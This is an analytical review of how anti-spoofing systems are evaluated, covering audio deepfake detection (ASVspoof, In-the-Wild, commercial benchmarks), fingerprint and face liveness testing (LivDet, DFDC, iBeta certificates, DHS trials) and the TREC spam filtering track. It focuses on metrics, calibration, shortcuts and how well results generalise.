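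For ASVspoof 5, the organisers replaced the studio speech with recordings that nearly 2,000 people had made on their own equipment. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that one group of contributors built speech-generating programs, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group then tuned its fakes until they fooled those detectors. The training set contained eight attacks, the development set eight others and the test set 16 more, though several of the 16 were modified versions of development attacks. Seven of the 16 added a filter designed to fool the detector, the speaker verifier or both. Before the final phase, teams could submit up to four times a day, and the organisers scored them on part of the test set. In the final phase, teams could submit only once and were scored on the whole set.

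RawNet2 and AASIST, two detector designs that had done well on earlier editions, had EERs of 36.0% and 29.1% on the new test. They were at a disadvantage because the attackers had tuned their fakes against detectors of the same designs. In the closed condition, where teams could train only on the organisers' data, the best entry had an EER of 8.6%. In the open condition, where teams could also use large pretrained speech models whose training data didn't overlap with the test, the best entry had an EER of 2.6%.

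### The tandem cost

A bank doesn't run a fake-voice detector by itself. The detector works alongside a speaker verifier, and a caller has to satisfy both. The pair can fail in four ways: the detector rejects a genuine customer, the verifier rejects a genuine customer, both accept a stranger using their own voice, or both accept a fake. *t-DCF* (2018) proposes a single score, the tandem detection cost, that covers all four. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) simplifies it. With one cost for turning away a customer, the formula is

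C_reject × π_customer × [D_reject + (1 − D_reject) × V_reject]
+ C_stranger × π_stranger × (1 − D_reject) × V_stranger
+ C_fake × π_fake × D_fake × V_fake.

The C terms are the costs of each mistake, and the π terms are the shares of calls from customers, strangers and fakes. D_reject is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects, and D_fake is the share of fakes it lets through. V_reject is the share of customers that the verifier rejects, and V_stranger and V_fake are the shares of strangers and fakes that it accepts.

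A low EER can be misleading. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls, of which 500 are fakes, and its verifier accepts 60% of the fakes. Without a detector, 300 fakes get in. If admitting one fake is as bad as rejecting ten honest callers, the ratio the ASVspoof 5 organisers chose, the loss is equivalent to 3,000 rejections. The bank then adds a detector with an EER of 3% and runs it at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Only nine fakes get in, which count as 90 rejections, but the detector also rejects 2,985 of the 99,500 honest callers, for a total of 3,075. Leaving aside the verifier's own mistakes about honest callers, this is slightly worse than having no detector.

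The bank could choose a threshold that rejects fewer customers, but the EER doesn't show how many fakes would then pass. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) makes this point about telephone banking, where nearly all callers are genuine. Results from Delgado and colleagues show that the EER can even improve while a detector misses more fakes at such a threshold. They trained one detector on extra fakes, made by passing genuine speech through speech-generating software. On most of the ASVspoof 5 test, its EER improved from 8.2% to 5.5%, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings, the share of fakes it missed rose from 46.7% to 48.4%.

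*t-DCF* also rescored leading entries from 2015 and 2017. When fakes were assumed to be rare, the detectors scored about the same. When fakes were assumed to be more common, some entries ranked differently than they had by EER. *An initial investigation on optimizing tandem speaker verification and countermeasure systems* (2020) notes that the formula treats the detector's and the verifier's decisions as independent. This is a weakness because, if the fakes that get past the detector are also the most convincing copies of the customer's voice, more will be accepted than the formula predicts.

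ASVspoof 5 had a separate track for complete systems, scored with a version of this cost that doesn't require the detector and verifier to be separate programs. The organisers' verifier scored 0.687 without a working detector. Adding AASIST, a respected detector, lowered the cost only to 0.681. The best entries scored 0.281 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one.

### Winning with an unusable threshold

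For detectors on their own, ASVspoof 5 replaced the EER with a detection cost like NIST's:

β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted), with β ≈ 1.90.

The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and weighted accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine recording, which gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. They ranked teams on the minimum detection cost. They also reported the actual detection cost, which NIST uses for its ranking, at a threshold of −ln β, or about −0.64.

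The winner of the closed condition had a minimum cost of 0.244 and an actual cost of 0.996. The winner of the open condition had a minimum cost of 0.075 and an actual cost of 1.000, the same actual cost as a detector that accepts every recording, fake or not. It would have accepted every recording because its builders had scaled its scores to lie between 0 and 1, which put them all above the threshold of −0.64. In both conditions, the third-place team had the lowest actual cost and would have won under NIST's rule.

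Calibrating a detector takes little work compared with designing a better one, and the organisers had encouraged it but not required it. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building these detectors, reports that calibrating one detector on the ASVspoof 5 development set lowered its actual detection cost on the test set from 0.417 to 0.224. The calibrated detector scored 0.047 on the development set, so a threshold that looked nearly perfect on familiar fakes worked much less well on new ones.

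### The silence shortcut

Text-to-speech programs usually produce no silence before or after the words, whereas people recorded in a studio pause before they start. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed this difference in the 2019 data and trained a small neural network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its EER on the test set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 2021 data, its EER was 19.9% for the phone fakes and 17.4% for the online fakes.

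The researchers then removed the silence from the recordings to find out how much full detectors depended on it.

| Detector and test | Where they removed the silence | EER with silence | EER without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, 2019 test | Training data | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| RawNet2, 2021 online fakes | Training data | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| RawNet2, 2021 phone fakes | Training data | 10.4% | 27.4% |
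| LSTM (a recurrent neural network), 2019 test | Test data only | 7.4% | 35.3% |

These increases probably overstate the problem somewhat. Real silence contains faint background and microphone noise that a speech program may fail to reproduce, so a detector can fairly use that noise as evidence. Trimming the silence removes this evidence along with the clue from the silence's length. But the 15.1% result came from length alone, and an attacker could defeat a detector that relied on length by adding half a second of room noise to a fake.

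Holding back 13 speech programs did not protect against this shortcut, because most of them left out the silence too. Organisers can keep the attacks secret and still leave the same accidental clue in both the training and test data.

The organisers responded by trimming the silences in a hidden part of the 2021 test and the beginning and end of every ASVspoof 5 test recording. Detectors may now be relying on other accidental clues. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) finds that the real and fake recordings in ASVspoof 5 differ in voice traits, which a detector could learn instead of signs of synthesis. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three detectors that perform similarly on ASVspoof 5 and found that they relied on different cues, including the parts of a recording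 that contain no speech.

### Found recordings

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of these detectors on fakes not made for a contest. They searched social networks and video sites for clips of 58 politicians and celebrities and collected 17.2 hours of fakes and 20.7 hours of real speech, now known as the In-the-Wild data set. For each fake, they looked for genuine clips of the same person with similar background noise, emotion and length. They then rebuilt twelve detector designs, trained them all on the 2019 ASVspoof data and tested them on both data sets. These are the results for six of the designs, using whole recordings.

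| Detector | EER, 2019 ASVspoof test | EER, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.2% | 37.2% |
| RawPC | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| RawNet2 | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| LCNN-LSTM | 6.2% | 61.5% |
| MesoInception | 10.0% | 37.4% |
| CRNNSpoof | 15.7% | 44.5% |

Müller and colleagues describe the increase in error as 200% to 1,000%, but for RawGAT-ST, which had the lowest error on both tests, error rose about thirtyfold. An EER above 50%, like LCNN-LSTM's, means the detector tended to score fakes higher than real speech.

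Rankings on the ASVspoof test carried over only weakly to the found recordings. CRNNSpoof had by far the highest error of the six detectors on the ASVspoof test, yet it did better than RawPC and LCNN-LSTM on the found recordings. The researchers also added the ASVspoof 2019 test set to the training data of the detector that did best on the found recordings, but its EER stayed at about 33%.

The fakes came from files whose publishers openly advertised them as deepfakes, so they may be better or worse than the ones criminals use. They are also all in English. The drop is still so large that an ASVspoof score very likely could not have predicted the error rate on any such material.

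Newer fakes might simply be better made. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated that explanation from the alternative, that new fakes have different flaws from the ones a detector has learned. Let E(A→B) be a detector's EER when researchers train it on collection A and test it on collection B. The increase in error on a new collection then splits into two parts:

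E(old→new) − E(old→old) = [E(new→new) − E(old→old)] + [E(old→new) − E(new→new)].

The first bracket measures hardness. If the new fakes are harder, a detector will do badly on them even after training on similar ones. The second bracket measures difference, the error that disappears once the detector has trained on similar material.

On In-the-Wild, RawNet2's EER was 40.6 percentage points higher than on the 2019 data. Hardness contributed −6.4 points, meaning the new fakes were easier for a detector trained on them, and difference contributed 47.0. The EER of a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, a large speech model that learns from unlabelled recordings, rose by 30.3 points, of which hardness contributed 0.1. To check that the method could detect hardness when it was present, the researchers cut test recordings to a quarter of a second. RawNet2's error then rose by 33.4 points, and by the method's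 estimate hardness accounted for 30.4 of them.

The split may understate hardness, because a detector trained on part of a collection can learn shortcuts specific to that collection, which would make its fakes look easier to detect than they are. But results for a leading entry in ASVspoof 5, the newest edition, also point to difference. The entry had an EER of 3.3% on that edition's test, and *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning* reports that its EER was 17.3% on the 2019 fakes and 18.7% on the 2021 fakes, even though those older fakes had not become harder to detect since 2019.

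### Phone calls, social media and fraud

Most public collections of fake speech contain the sound file as the speech program produced it. A criminal calling a bank has to play that file through a loudspeaker or feed it into the phone, and the phone network then compresses it. Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft reproduced the whole sequence. Eighty participants acted out honest and fraudulent conversations with call-centre agents, using voice-cloning tools of their choice. The calls produced 2,263 segments, 1,120 of them with fakes, and the researchers kept all of them out of the training data.

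Detectors trained on public collections missed far more fakes on these calls than on public test sets. The researchers then added fakes they had sent over the phone to the training data, along with the practice fakes described earlier. The strongest detector overall caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, while flagging 1% of genuine speech. The calls were role-play. The collection is also private, so other laboratories can't repeat the test. Still, the test is much closer to a bank's situation than any ASVspoof edition.

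Other researchers have continued to collect recordings from the internet, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 collections of fake audio and built AUDDT, a free toolkit that runs a detector on all of them. They built it because researchers had tested most detectors on only a narrow set of collections, which left their real-world performance uncertain. Gao, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)*, tested 22 recent detectors on cloned voices of public figures with added noise and deliberate distortions, and found that performance fell by 43% for models trained on existing data sets.

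In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, looking at the threshold as well as the EER. The best on social media, a version of AASIST built on wav2vec 2.0, had an EER of 7.4% on the ASVspoof test and 10.6% on In-the-Wild, a fairly small loss. But its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reflects both kinds of error, fell from 91.4% at the threshold chosen using the In-the-Wild answers to 77.6% at the threshold chosen on ASVspoof 5, and to 64.7% at the natural-looking threshold of a 50% probability.

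On SocialDF, a newer collection of mostly Instagram videos, the same detector's EER was 49.6% on the first four seconds of each recording and 37.9% on whole recordings. SocialDF labels entire videos, so some of its fakes may have altered images but genuine sound, and no audio detector could be expected to catch those. When Schäfer and Steinebach averaged scores over whole recordings and used the 50% threshold, all three detectors they tried classified every recording as genuine.

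In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) widened the test to 14 languages, seven platforms and 180 public figures. Eleven detectors had EERs between 40% and 50%. One of them had an EER of 0.15% on the 2019 ASVspoof test, 7.25% on In-the-Wild and 49.4% on ML-ITW. Some languages have few recordings. A few labels may also be wrong, because the researchers identified some of the fakes by judging that the public figure would not have said those words. They excluded doubtful cases, and labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain error rates this close to guessing.

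Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, used the most relevant material, because its fraudulent recordings came from criminals. From 9,146 web addresses connected with online fraud campaigns, they collected 352 verified fraudulent videos, mostly scam advertisements, and 590 real clips. Detectors trained on standard benchmarks performed poorly on them. However, a scam advertisement addresses the public and doesn't have to get past a bank's voice check.

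### What better training recovered

If detectors lose accuracy mainly because real recordings differ from their training data, training on more realistic recordings should recover much of that loss, and several studies found that it did. Gajewska and colleagues first added noise and compression to ordinary training data, which helped only modestly. Adding real fraud recordings improved detection significantly, even though the people in the test recordings did not appear in the training recordings. At Microsoft, the full training mix improved detection by 57% on the role-played calls. A small detector with about 3.6 million parameters, trained on that mix, caught 89.4% of the fakes fed into the phone and outperformed detectors nearly ninety times its size that were trained only on public collections.

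*Cross-Technology Generalization in Synthesized Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on just 102 samples from one commercial voice generator had an EER of 3.3% on generators it had not been trained on. Different generators therefore seem to produce some of the same flaws, at least before a phone line or social media site alters the sound.

Speech models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled audio made an even bigger difference. One ASVspoof 5 team had an EER of 26.2% in the closed condition and 3.4% in the open one, where it could use such a model. In Li and colleagues' tests, plain AASIST had an EER of 52.1% on In-the-Wild, while AASIST built on a large multilingual speech model had 7.25%, though both were trained on the 2019 ASVspoof fakes. Progress did carry over, since by 2026 a detector trained on data from an old contest could work tolerably on found recordings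 that every design in the 2022 study had handled badly.

The advantage disappeared when the same two detectors were tested on the 14-language collection, with EERs of 41.9% for the plain version and 49.4% for the one with the speech model. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) found that detectors built on large speech models and tuned only on English still performed well in other languages. Language alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, and the platforms' processing and newer speech programs may matter more.

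Li and colleagues also trained one detector design separately on each of eight datasets. Training on SpoofCeleb, which contains celebrity speech from online videos, gave the lowest error on the 14-language test, 27.7%, compared with 42.9% for ASVspoof 5. The choice of training data matters, but even the lowest error rate is too high for almost any use.

Retraining works well for fakes that resemble the new training data, so an operator who collects fresh attacks and retrains regularly can expect a useful detector. This evidence supports a more moderate view than *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025), which argues that more data can't close the gap for good because the flaws that separate real from synthetic speech vary with the circumstances and keep changing. A contest that tests each entry once on a fixed collection doesn't measure how quickly a supplier can collect new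 attacks and retrain.

### Detectors on the market

The contests have close links with industry. The ASVspoof 5 organisers included staff from Microsoft and from Pindrop, a voice security company that also sponsored the workshop. It is harder to find out how well commercial detectors work. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, published by a testing company, says that vendors advertise accuracies of around 99%, each measured on the vendor's own test set and threshold.

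In May 2026 Podonos tested four commercial and four free detectors on recordings from modern voice-cloning tools and kept the answers private. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports the results. Resemble AI's detector was 98.05% accurate, missing 1.4% of fakes and flagging 2.5% of real recordings as fake. Aurigin AI's was more than 96% accurate, and Hive's was 83.5% accurate. Reality Defender's was 71.3% accurate and flagged 53.7% of real recordings as fake. Each of the four free detectors was right less than two thirds of the time.

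Two of these companies have commented on the problem in their marketing, so their claims deserve some caution. Resemble AI, which came first, says vendors often know the test data and can train on it. Reality Defender says detectors trained on studio recordings lose accuracy sharply on real-world audio, and it presents its new method as a remedy.

The Podonos results are better evidence than a vendor's own figure, and they show that some products detect fakes made with current cloning tools far better than free detectors do. They don't give the error rate on a bank's phone line. If one call in 1,000 were fake, as in the earlier bank example, and Resemble AI's error rates held there, only about 4% of the calls its detector flagged would be fake. A bank would need a stricter threshold, and the results don't show how many fakes the detector would then miss.

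## Detecting fake faces and fingerprints: contests, certification and trials of products

An app that recognises a face or a fingerprint also has to check that the face or finger is real, because someone may present a photograph, a mask or a moulded copy. The industry calls this liveness detection, and standards documents call it presentation attack detection. A liveness detector can miss a fake or reject a genuine user. Buyers can find evidence about both errors in academic contests, laboratory certificates and government trials of commercial products, but the same product can get very different results depending on the test.

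### LivDet and the materials it held back

In LivDet's fingerprint contest, which began in 2009, teams train software on the organisers' images of real and fake fingerprints, then submit it for the organisers to test on new images. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) covers the seven editions up to 2021, over which the number of entries rose from 4 to 23.

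The organisers used much the same materials to make the fakes in the first three editions, and suspected that teams were tuning their detectors to those materials. In 2015 they included some materials only in the test set, and from 2017 the training and test sets shared no materials. The error rates below are averages for the three best entries in each edition.

| Edition | Fake materials in the test | Genuine fingers rejected | Fakes accepted |
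|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Familiar | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| 2011 | Familiar | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| 2013 | Familiar | 6.3% | 21.6% |
| 2015 | Some unseen | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2017 | All unseen | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | All unseen | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 2021 | All unseen, and a new way of making fakes | 1.1% | 27.0% |

Up to 2019, errors fell even as the test became harder, and Micheletto and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to neural networks. The 2017 figures probably make the detectors look better than they were, because novices made some of the fakes and some people's fingers appeared in both the training and test sets.

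In 2021 the leading entries accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021) say in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* that a new method of making fakes particularly affected the results. It starts from a print the victim has left behind, so the victim doesn't have to cooperate. But the top three entries also accepted 17.1% of fakes made the old way. Micheletto and colleagues suspect the training data, which for the first time included no glue-like material. The two glue-like materials in the test were the hardest to detect, and one of them had been much easier to detect in 2019, when the training data included glue.

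The 5% error rates of 2017 and 2019 therefore applied to unseen materials that happened to resemble those in the training data, and an attacker has no reason to choose such a material.

LivDet also runs a smaller contest for complete fingerprint scanners, which is closer to what a buyer needs. The organisers recruit people, make fakes and test each device at a threshold fixed in advance. In 2017 the best of nine devices accepted 1.6% of fakes and rejected 1.3% of genuine fingers. Another accepted only 0.4% of fakes but rejected 18.4% of genuine fingers. Even the best device accepted 10% of the fakes made from one modelling material, and that rate matters more than the average if attackers learn which material works.

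### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In 2019–2020, Facebook ran a contest to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's, because it wanted to find such videos on its platforms. The contest cost around $10 million, according to Engadget. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors and released 119,154 ten-second training clips, 100,000 of them fake. A public leaderboard scored entries on 4,000 more clips of the same kind. For the final ranking, Facebook ran the teams' software on 10,000 clips withheld from the teams, half of which came from the internet.

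Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 2,114 participants and 35,109 submitted models. The top model on the public leaderboard was 82.56% accurate. On the sealed set, where guessing would have scored 50%, the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18% accurate. It had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four finishers had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

The contest ranked entries by log loss, which is minus the average natural logarithm of the probability a detector gives to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers "50%" every time scores 0.693. Dolhansky and colleagues report separate scores for the two halves of the sealed set.

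| Final place | Log loss, contest videos | Log loss, internet videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2. WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3. NtechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4. Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5. The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

NtechLab did best of the five on the contest videos and worst on the internet videos, where it would have scored better by answering "50%" every time. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, so poor calibration probably explains part of this. The best models could still tell real from fake to some extent, scoring the fake higher about 73% of the time when given one real and one fake video from the internet.

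Dolhansky and colleagues found that, across all entries, those that scored well on contest videos also tended to score well on internet videos. But about 40% of the entries did worse than a constant answer of "50%", and any test can easily separate those from competent ones. Among the top five, the order on contest videos was almost the reverse of the order on internet videos. Choosing entries by their combined score tends to produce such a pattern, so it doesn't show that skill on contest videos hurts performance on internet videos. Still, the public leaderboard was clearly a poor guide to which leading entry to pick.

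The rarity of deepfakes would have been a further problem in use. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. At a strict threshold where the winning entry caught 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. If half of the internet videos were fake, as in the sealed set overall, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the real ones. At that error rate, with one fake per million videos, only about one flagged video in 20,000 would be fake. The organisers had worked out a measure that corrects for rarity, but they ranked entries by log loss because the corrected figures were tiny and noisy.

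Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said its engineers would probably borrow ideas from the winning entry but would not run the same software, partly so that people couldn't work out how to trick it (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*). The contest rules required the winner to publish the code. Engadget reported that Facebook also already had its own detector. Other companies can run the published code without saying so, and there is little public evidence that any do. ID R&D, which finished eighth, later sold a liveness detector that stopped every attack in a government trial, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. That result reflects well on the company, but it doesn't establish that the contest entry became the product.

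Organisers of newer contests have tried to make tests less predictable. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest with 337 participants and 57 final entries. The organisers degraded the test images in undisclosed ways and gave teams only 24 hours to process the unlabelled images.

### What a laboratory certificate covers

A company buying a face check is more likely to see a certificate than a contest score. The certificate will usually mention ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing liveness detectors and reporting the results. The standard sets no pass level. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a supplier's guide, describes the standard as a method of measurement that does not grant a seal or define levels of conformance.

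Laboratories such as iBeta, which is accredited through a NIST programme, set the test levels. Level 1 covers simple attacks, such as photographs, videos and paper masks, and Level 2 covers realistic dolls and three-dimensional masks, according to Biometric Update's *Veridas ISO/IEC compliance confirmed for level 2 biometric liveness detection by iBeta*. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta added a Level 3 in 2025 for sophisticated, targeted attacks, starting with faces.

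A supplier that passes receives a letter with quite a narrow scope. iBeta's *Payface PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) covers particular versions of an app on one Samsung phone and one iPhone. Testing took two and a half weeks, and the contract set the level of attack. iBeta's *EyeVerify PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2021) covers tests with two iPhones and six people. Neither letter is evidence about a later version of the software or a cheaper phone.

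Perfect results are less informative than they look. Innovatrics says its product detected all 1,500 attempted spoofs in iBeta's tests and accepted every genuine login. If the attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident that the product misses less than about 0.2% of spoofs. But they probably weren't independent, since a laboratory reuses the same few people and fakes. The evidence about honest users can be much weaker. If a product accepts all of six randomly chosen people, it could still reject up to 39% of the public, at the same level of confidence.

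Buyers ask for certificates largely because doing so has become normal. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) says that most businesses and some government bodies require ISO 30107 conformance in the biometric products they consider, though iBeta sells the tests and so has an interest in saying this. A certificate also gives buyers a quick way to exclude products that a printed photograph can fool.

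The ISO/IEC (2023) standard covers only attacks at the capture device, which for a face check is the camera, and excludes the security of the system as a whole. It therefore doesn't cover attackers who bypass the camera by feeding fake video directly into the software. A product can hold a valid certificate and have no defence against this kind of attack.

### Homeland Security's trials

The US Department of Homeland Security tests products that let people prove their identity online by photographing an identity document and their own face. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that having new people use a product under realistic conditions costs more and is harder to repeat than running software on stored images, but it includes the effects of devices, lighting and behaviour.

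In 2023, NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on stored images. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) found in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well. Some other types of attack produced high error rates for every algorithm, even though all the types were publicly known.

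Homeland Security's 2024 trial of liveness-detection products covered six active ones, which ask the user to do something such as move their head, and 15 passive ones, which check an ordinary selfie or video. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the benchmark was an error rate below 3%, both for rejecting genuine users and for accepting attacks. About 660 volunteers took part, and the testers made more than 1,200 attacks.

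None of the active products met the benchmark for genuine users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the active products accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. They wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. The median passive product rejected no genuine users, although the worst rejected 38%. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. One product missed 88% of the attacks that used printouts or screens, while the median product missed 2% of them.

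The passive products had an advantage because the department tested them on stored images that staff had helped people take in good light. Howard and colleagues then tested nine commercial passive products on new images from 634 volunteers. Eight of the nine were already in use, and the suppliers had set all of them to reject about 1% of genuine users. The table gives the share of genuine users that five of the products actually rejected, on whichever of three phones gave the worst result.

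| Product | Office light, with staff help | Automatic capture, no help | Low light, with staff help |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| Share of all nine products below 3% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

A buyer who saw only the office-light results couldn't have told product C from product G. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of supplier. This test included no attacks, but its results still matter for security, because an operator who rejects too many customers will be under pressure to loosen the threshold, which would let in more fakes.

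The department tested six active and 12 passive products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive products met the minimum standard for genuine users, but only Paravision's met the standard for attacks. It rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of attacks. Idemia's was the only active product to meet every minimum standard, with error rates of 4.8% and 3.3%, so two of the 18 products passed overall. Paravision's product chief described the results as a shift in the market towards passive products, but one success among 12 is weak evidence for that.

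Liveness detection is also only one of the checks a customer must pass. The department evaluated 3,024 combinations of liveness detection, face matching and document checking, according to *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) by SAIC, the company whose staff carry out the department's tests. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Errors accumulate quickly across checks, so three independent checks that each accept 77% of genuine users will together accept 46%. A careful buyer would do better than the median, because the combinations tested include many that nobody would choose.

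### What buyers learned, and at what cost

Buyers could learn the most about how products would perform in use from Homeland Security's trials. These measured both missed attacks and rejected genuine users on commercial products, with hundreds of new people and more than one phone. A certificate can leave a lot unknown, as Identy.io's face technology shows. It had passed iBeta's Level 1 and Level 2 tests without an error of either kind. In the 2025 Rally it again stopped every attack, but Biometric Update reports that it rejected 6% of genuine users and missed the minimum standard, though the versions tested may have differed. At a bank with a million customers, a 6% rejection rate would lock out 60,000 people.

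A serious drawback for buyers is that the department publishes the trial results under code names. Suppliers can reveal which product is theirs, but most of those that do so did well. A buyer can learn that Paravision led the passive group, but not who sells the product that missed 88% of simple attacks. The trials also used paid volunteers and staged attacks, so they don't measure error rates in real use. A General Services Administration study cited by SAIC came closer to doing so by testing five complete services, and found that the median one accepted 85% of genuine users.

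Better evidence usually costs more to gather. A certificate can take a few weeks and a handful of people, while the government trials needed a dedicated facility, hundreds of paid volunteers and a large set of fakes. SAIC says many organisations can't afford to do such testing themselves, but it sells testing and so benefits from that conclusion. Spending more doesn't guarantee useful evidence, since Facebook's $10 million contest gave buyers no error rate for any product on sale.

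A bank can do part of the testing fairly cheaply. Howard and colleagues found the largest differences between products by changing the lighting and removing the staff, without making any fakes. A bank could run a similar test with its own customers and their phones, and rely on a public trial to test attacks.

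## Spam filtering: the TREC Spam Track and filters in service

Spammers send real attacks to almost every mailbox, so organisers of a spam-filtering contest don't have to make their own. Legitimate mail is harder to obtain because few people will let strangers read theirs. Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo found a way to test filters on private mail without publishing it. In 2005 they started the Spam Track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared tasks hosted by NIST. The track ran for three years and produced some of the most direct evidence on whether results from public data hold for real users.

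### Replaying a mailbox

A mail filter classifies messages one at a time and learns from its user's corrections. The software described in Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* imitated this. It gave each filter the messages in a collection one by one, oldest first, with their original headers. For each message, the filter returned a verdict, spam or good mail, and a score for how likely the message was to be spam. The software then gave the filter the true label, which it could learn from before the next message.

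The filters had no separate training period, so mistakes they made while learning counted against them. They also had no internet access during the test, so they could not use live blacklists of known spam senders. Such lists change daily, and the organisers wanted a test that others could repeat.

The organisers checked the labels with unusual care. They ran several filters on each collection, had a person recheck every message where a filter disagreed with the label, and repeated this until no labels changed. One volunteer, "Mr X", had been correcting his own filter for eight months, yet 421 spam messages were still labelled as good mail in his records. Measured against those labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to lose about 4.5% of his good mail.

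### Two scores that avoid choosing a cost

In spam filtering, a false alarm is a good message marked as spam, and a miss is spam that gets through. The organisers thought false alarms were considerably worse but didn't want to say how much worse, so they chose two main measures that don't require a figure for this.

One measure is the area above the ROC curve, a graph of the two error rates at every threshold. It equals the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a lower spam score than a randomly chosen good one. The area is 0% for a perfect filter and 50% for guessing. The best entry in 2005 had an area of 0.019% on the public mail, so it put about one in 5,300 such pairs in the wrong order.

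The other measure, the logistic average, uses only the filter's verdicts. It converts each error rate p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the two, and converts the result back into a rate:

odds(average) = √[odds(false-alarm rate) × odds(miss rate)].

The same entry lost 0.23% of good mail and let through 0.95% of spam. As odds, these rates are 0.002305 and 0.009591. Their product is 0.0000221, and the square root of that is 0.00470. Converting this back to a percentage gives a logistic average of 0.47%. The ordinary average is 0.59%.

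The logistic average improves by the same amount whether a filter halves its odds of losing good mail or its odds of passing spam. A filter that loses ten times as much good mail but passes a tenth as much spam therefore gets roughly the same score, though most users would refuse that trade.

### Bogofilter and the research entries

Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, reports that the first edition tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on four collections totalling 318,482 messages. Twelve groups entered 44 of the filters, and the organisers added nine versions of popular free ones, including Bogofilter, which many mail administrators already used. Bogofilter judges a message by how often its words have appeared in earlier spam and earlier good mail. The best research entry, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, used data compression. Such a filter builds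 one compression model from spam and another from good mail, then checks which compresses a new message better.

These are results for five of the filters on the public collection.

| Filter | Good mail lost | Spam passed | Logistic average | Spam passed at a threshold that loses 0.1% of good mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 0.30% | 3.4% |
| Jožef Stefan Institute | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.47% | 1.8% |
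| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 0.63% | 2.6% |
| IBM SpamGuru | 2.38% | 0.20% | 0.69% | 3.6% |
| DSPAM | 1.04% | 0.99% | 1.01% | 88.8% |

Bogofilter had the best logistic average, but its users would have seen very different errors from users of the compression filter. Bogofilter lost about three of 39,399 good messages and let through about 5,500 of 52,790 spam messages. The compression filter lost about 90 good messages and let through about 500 spam messages.

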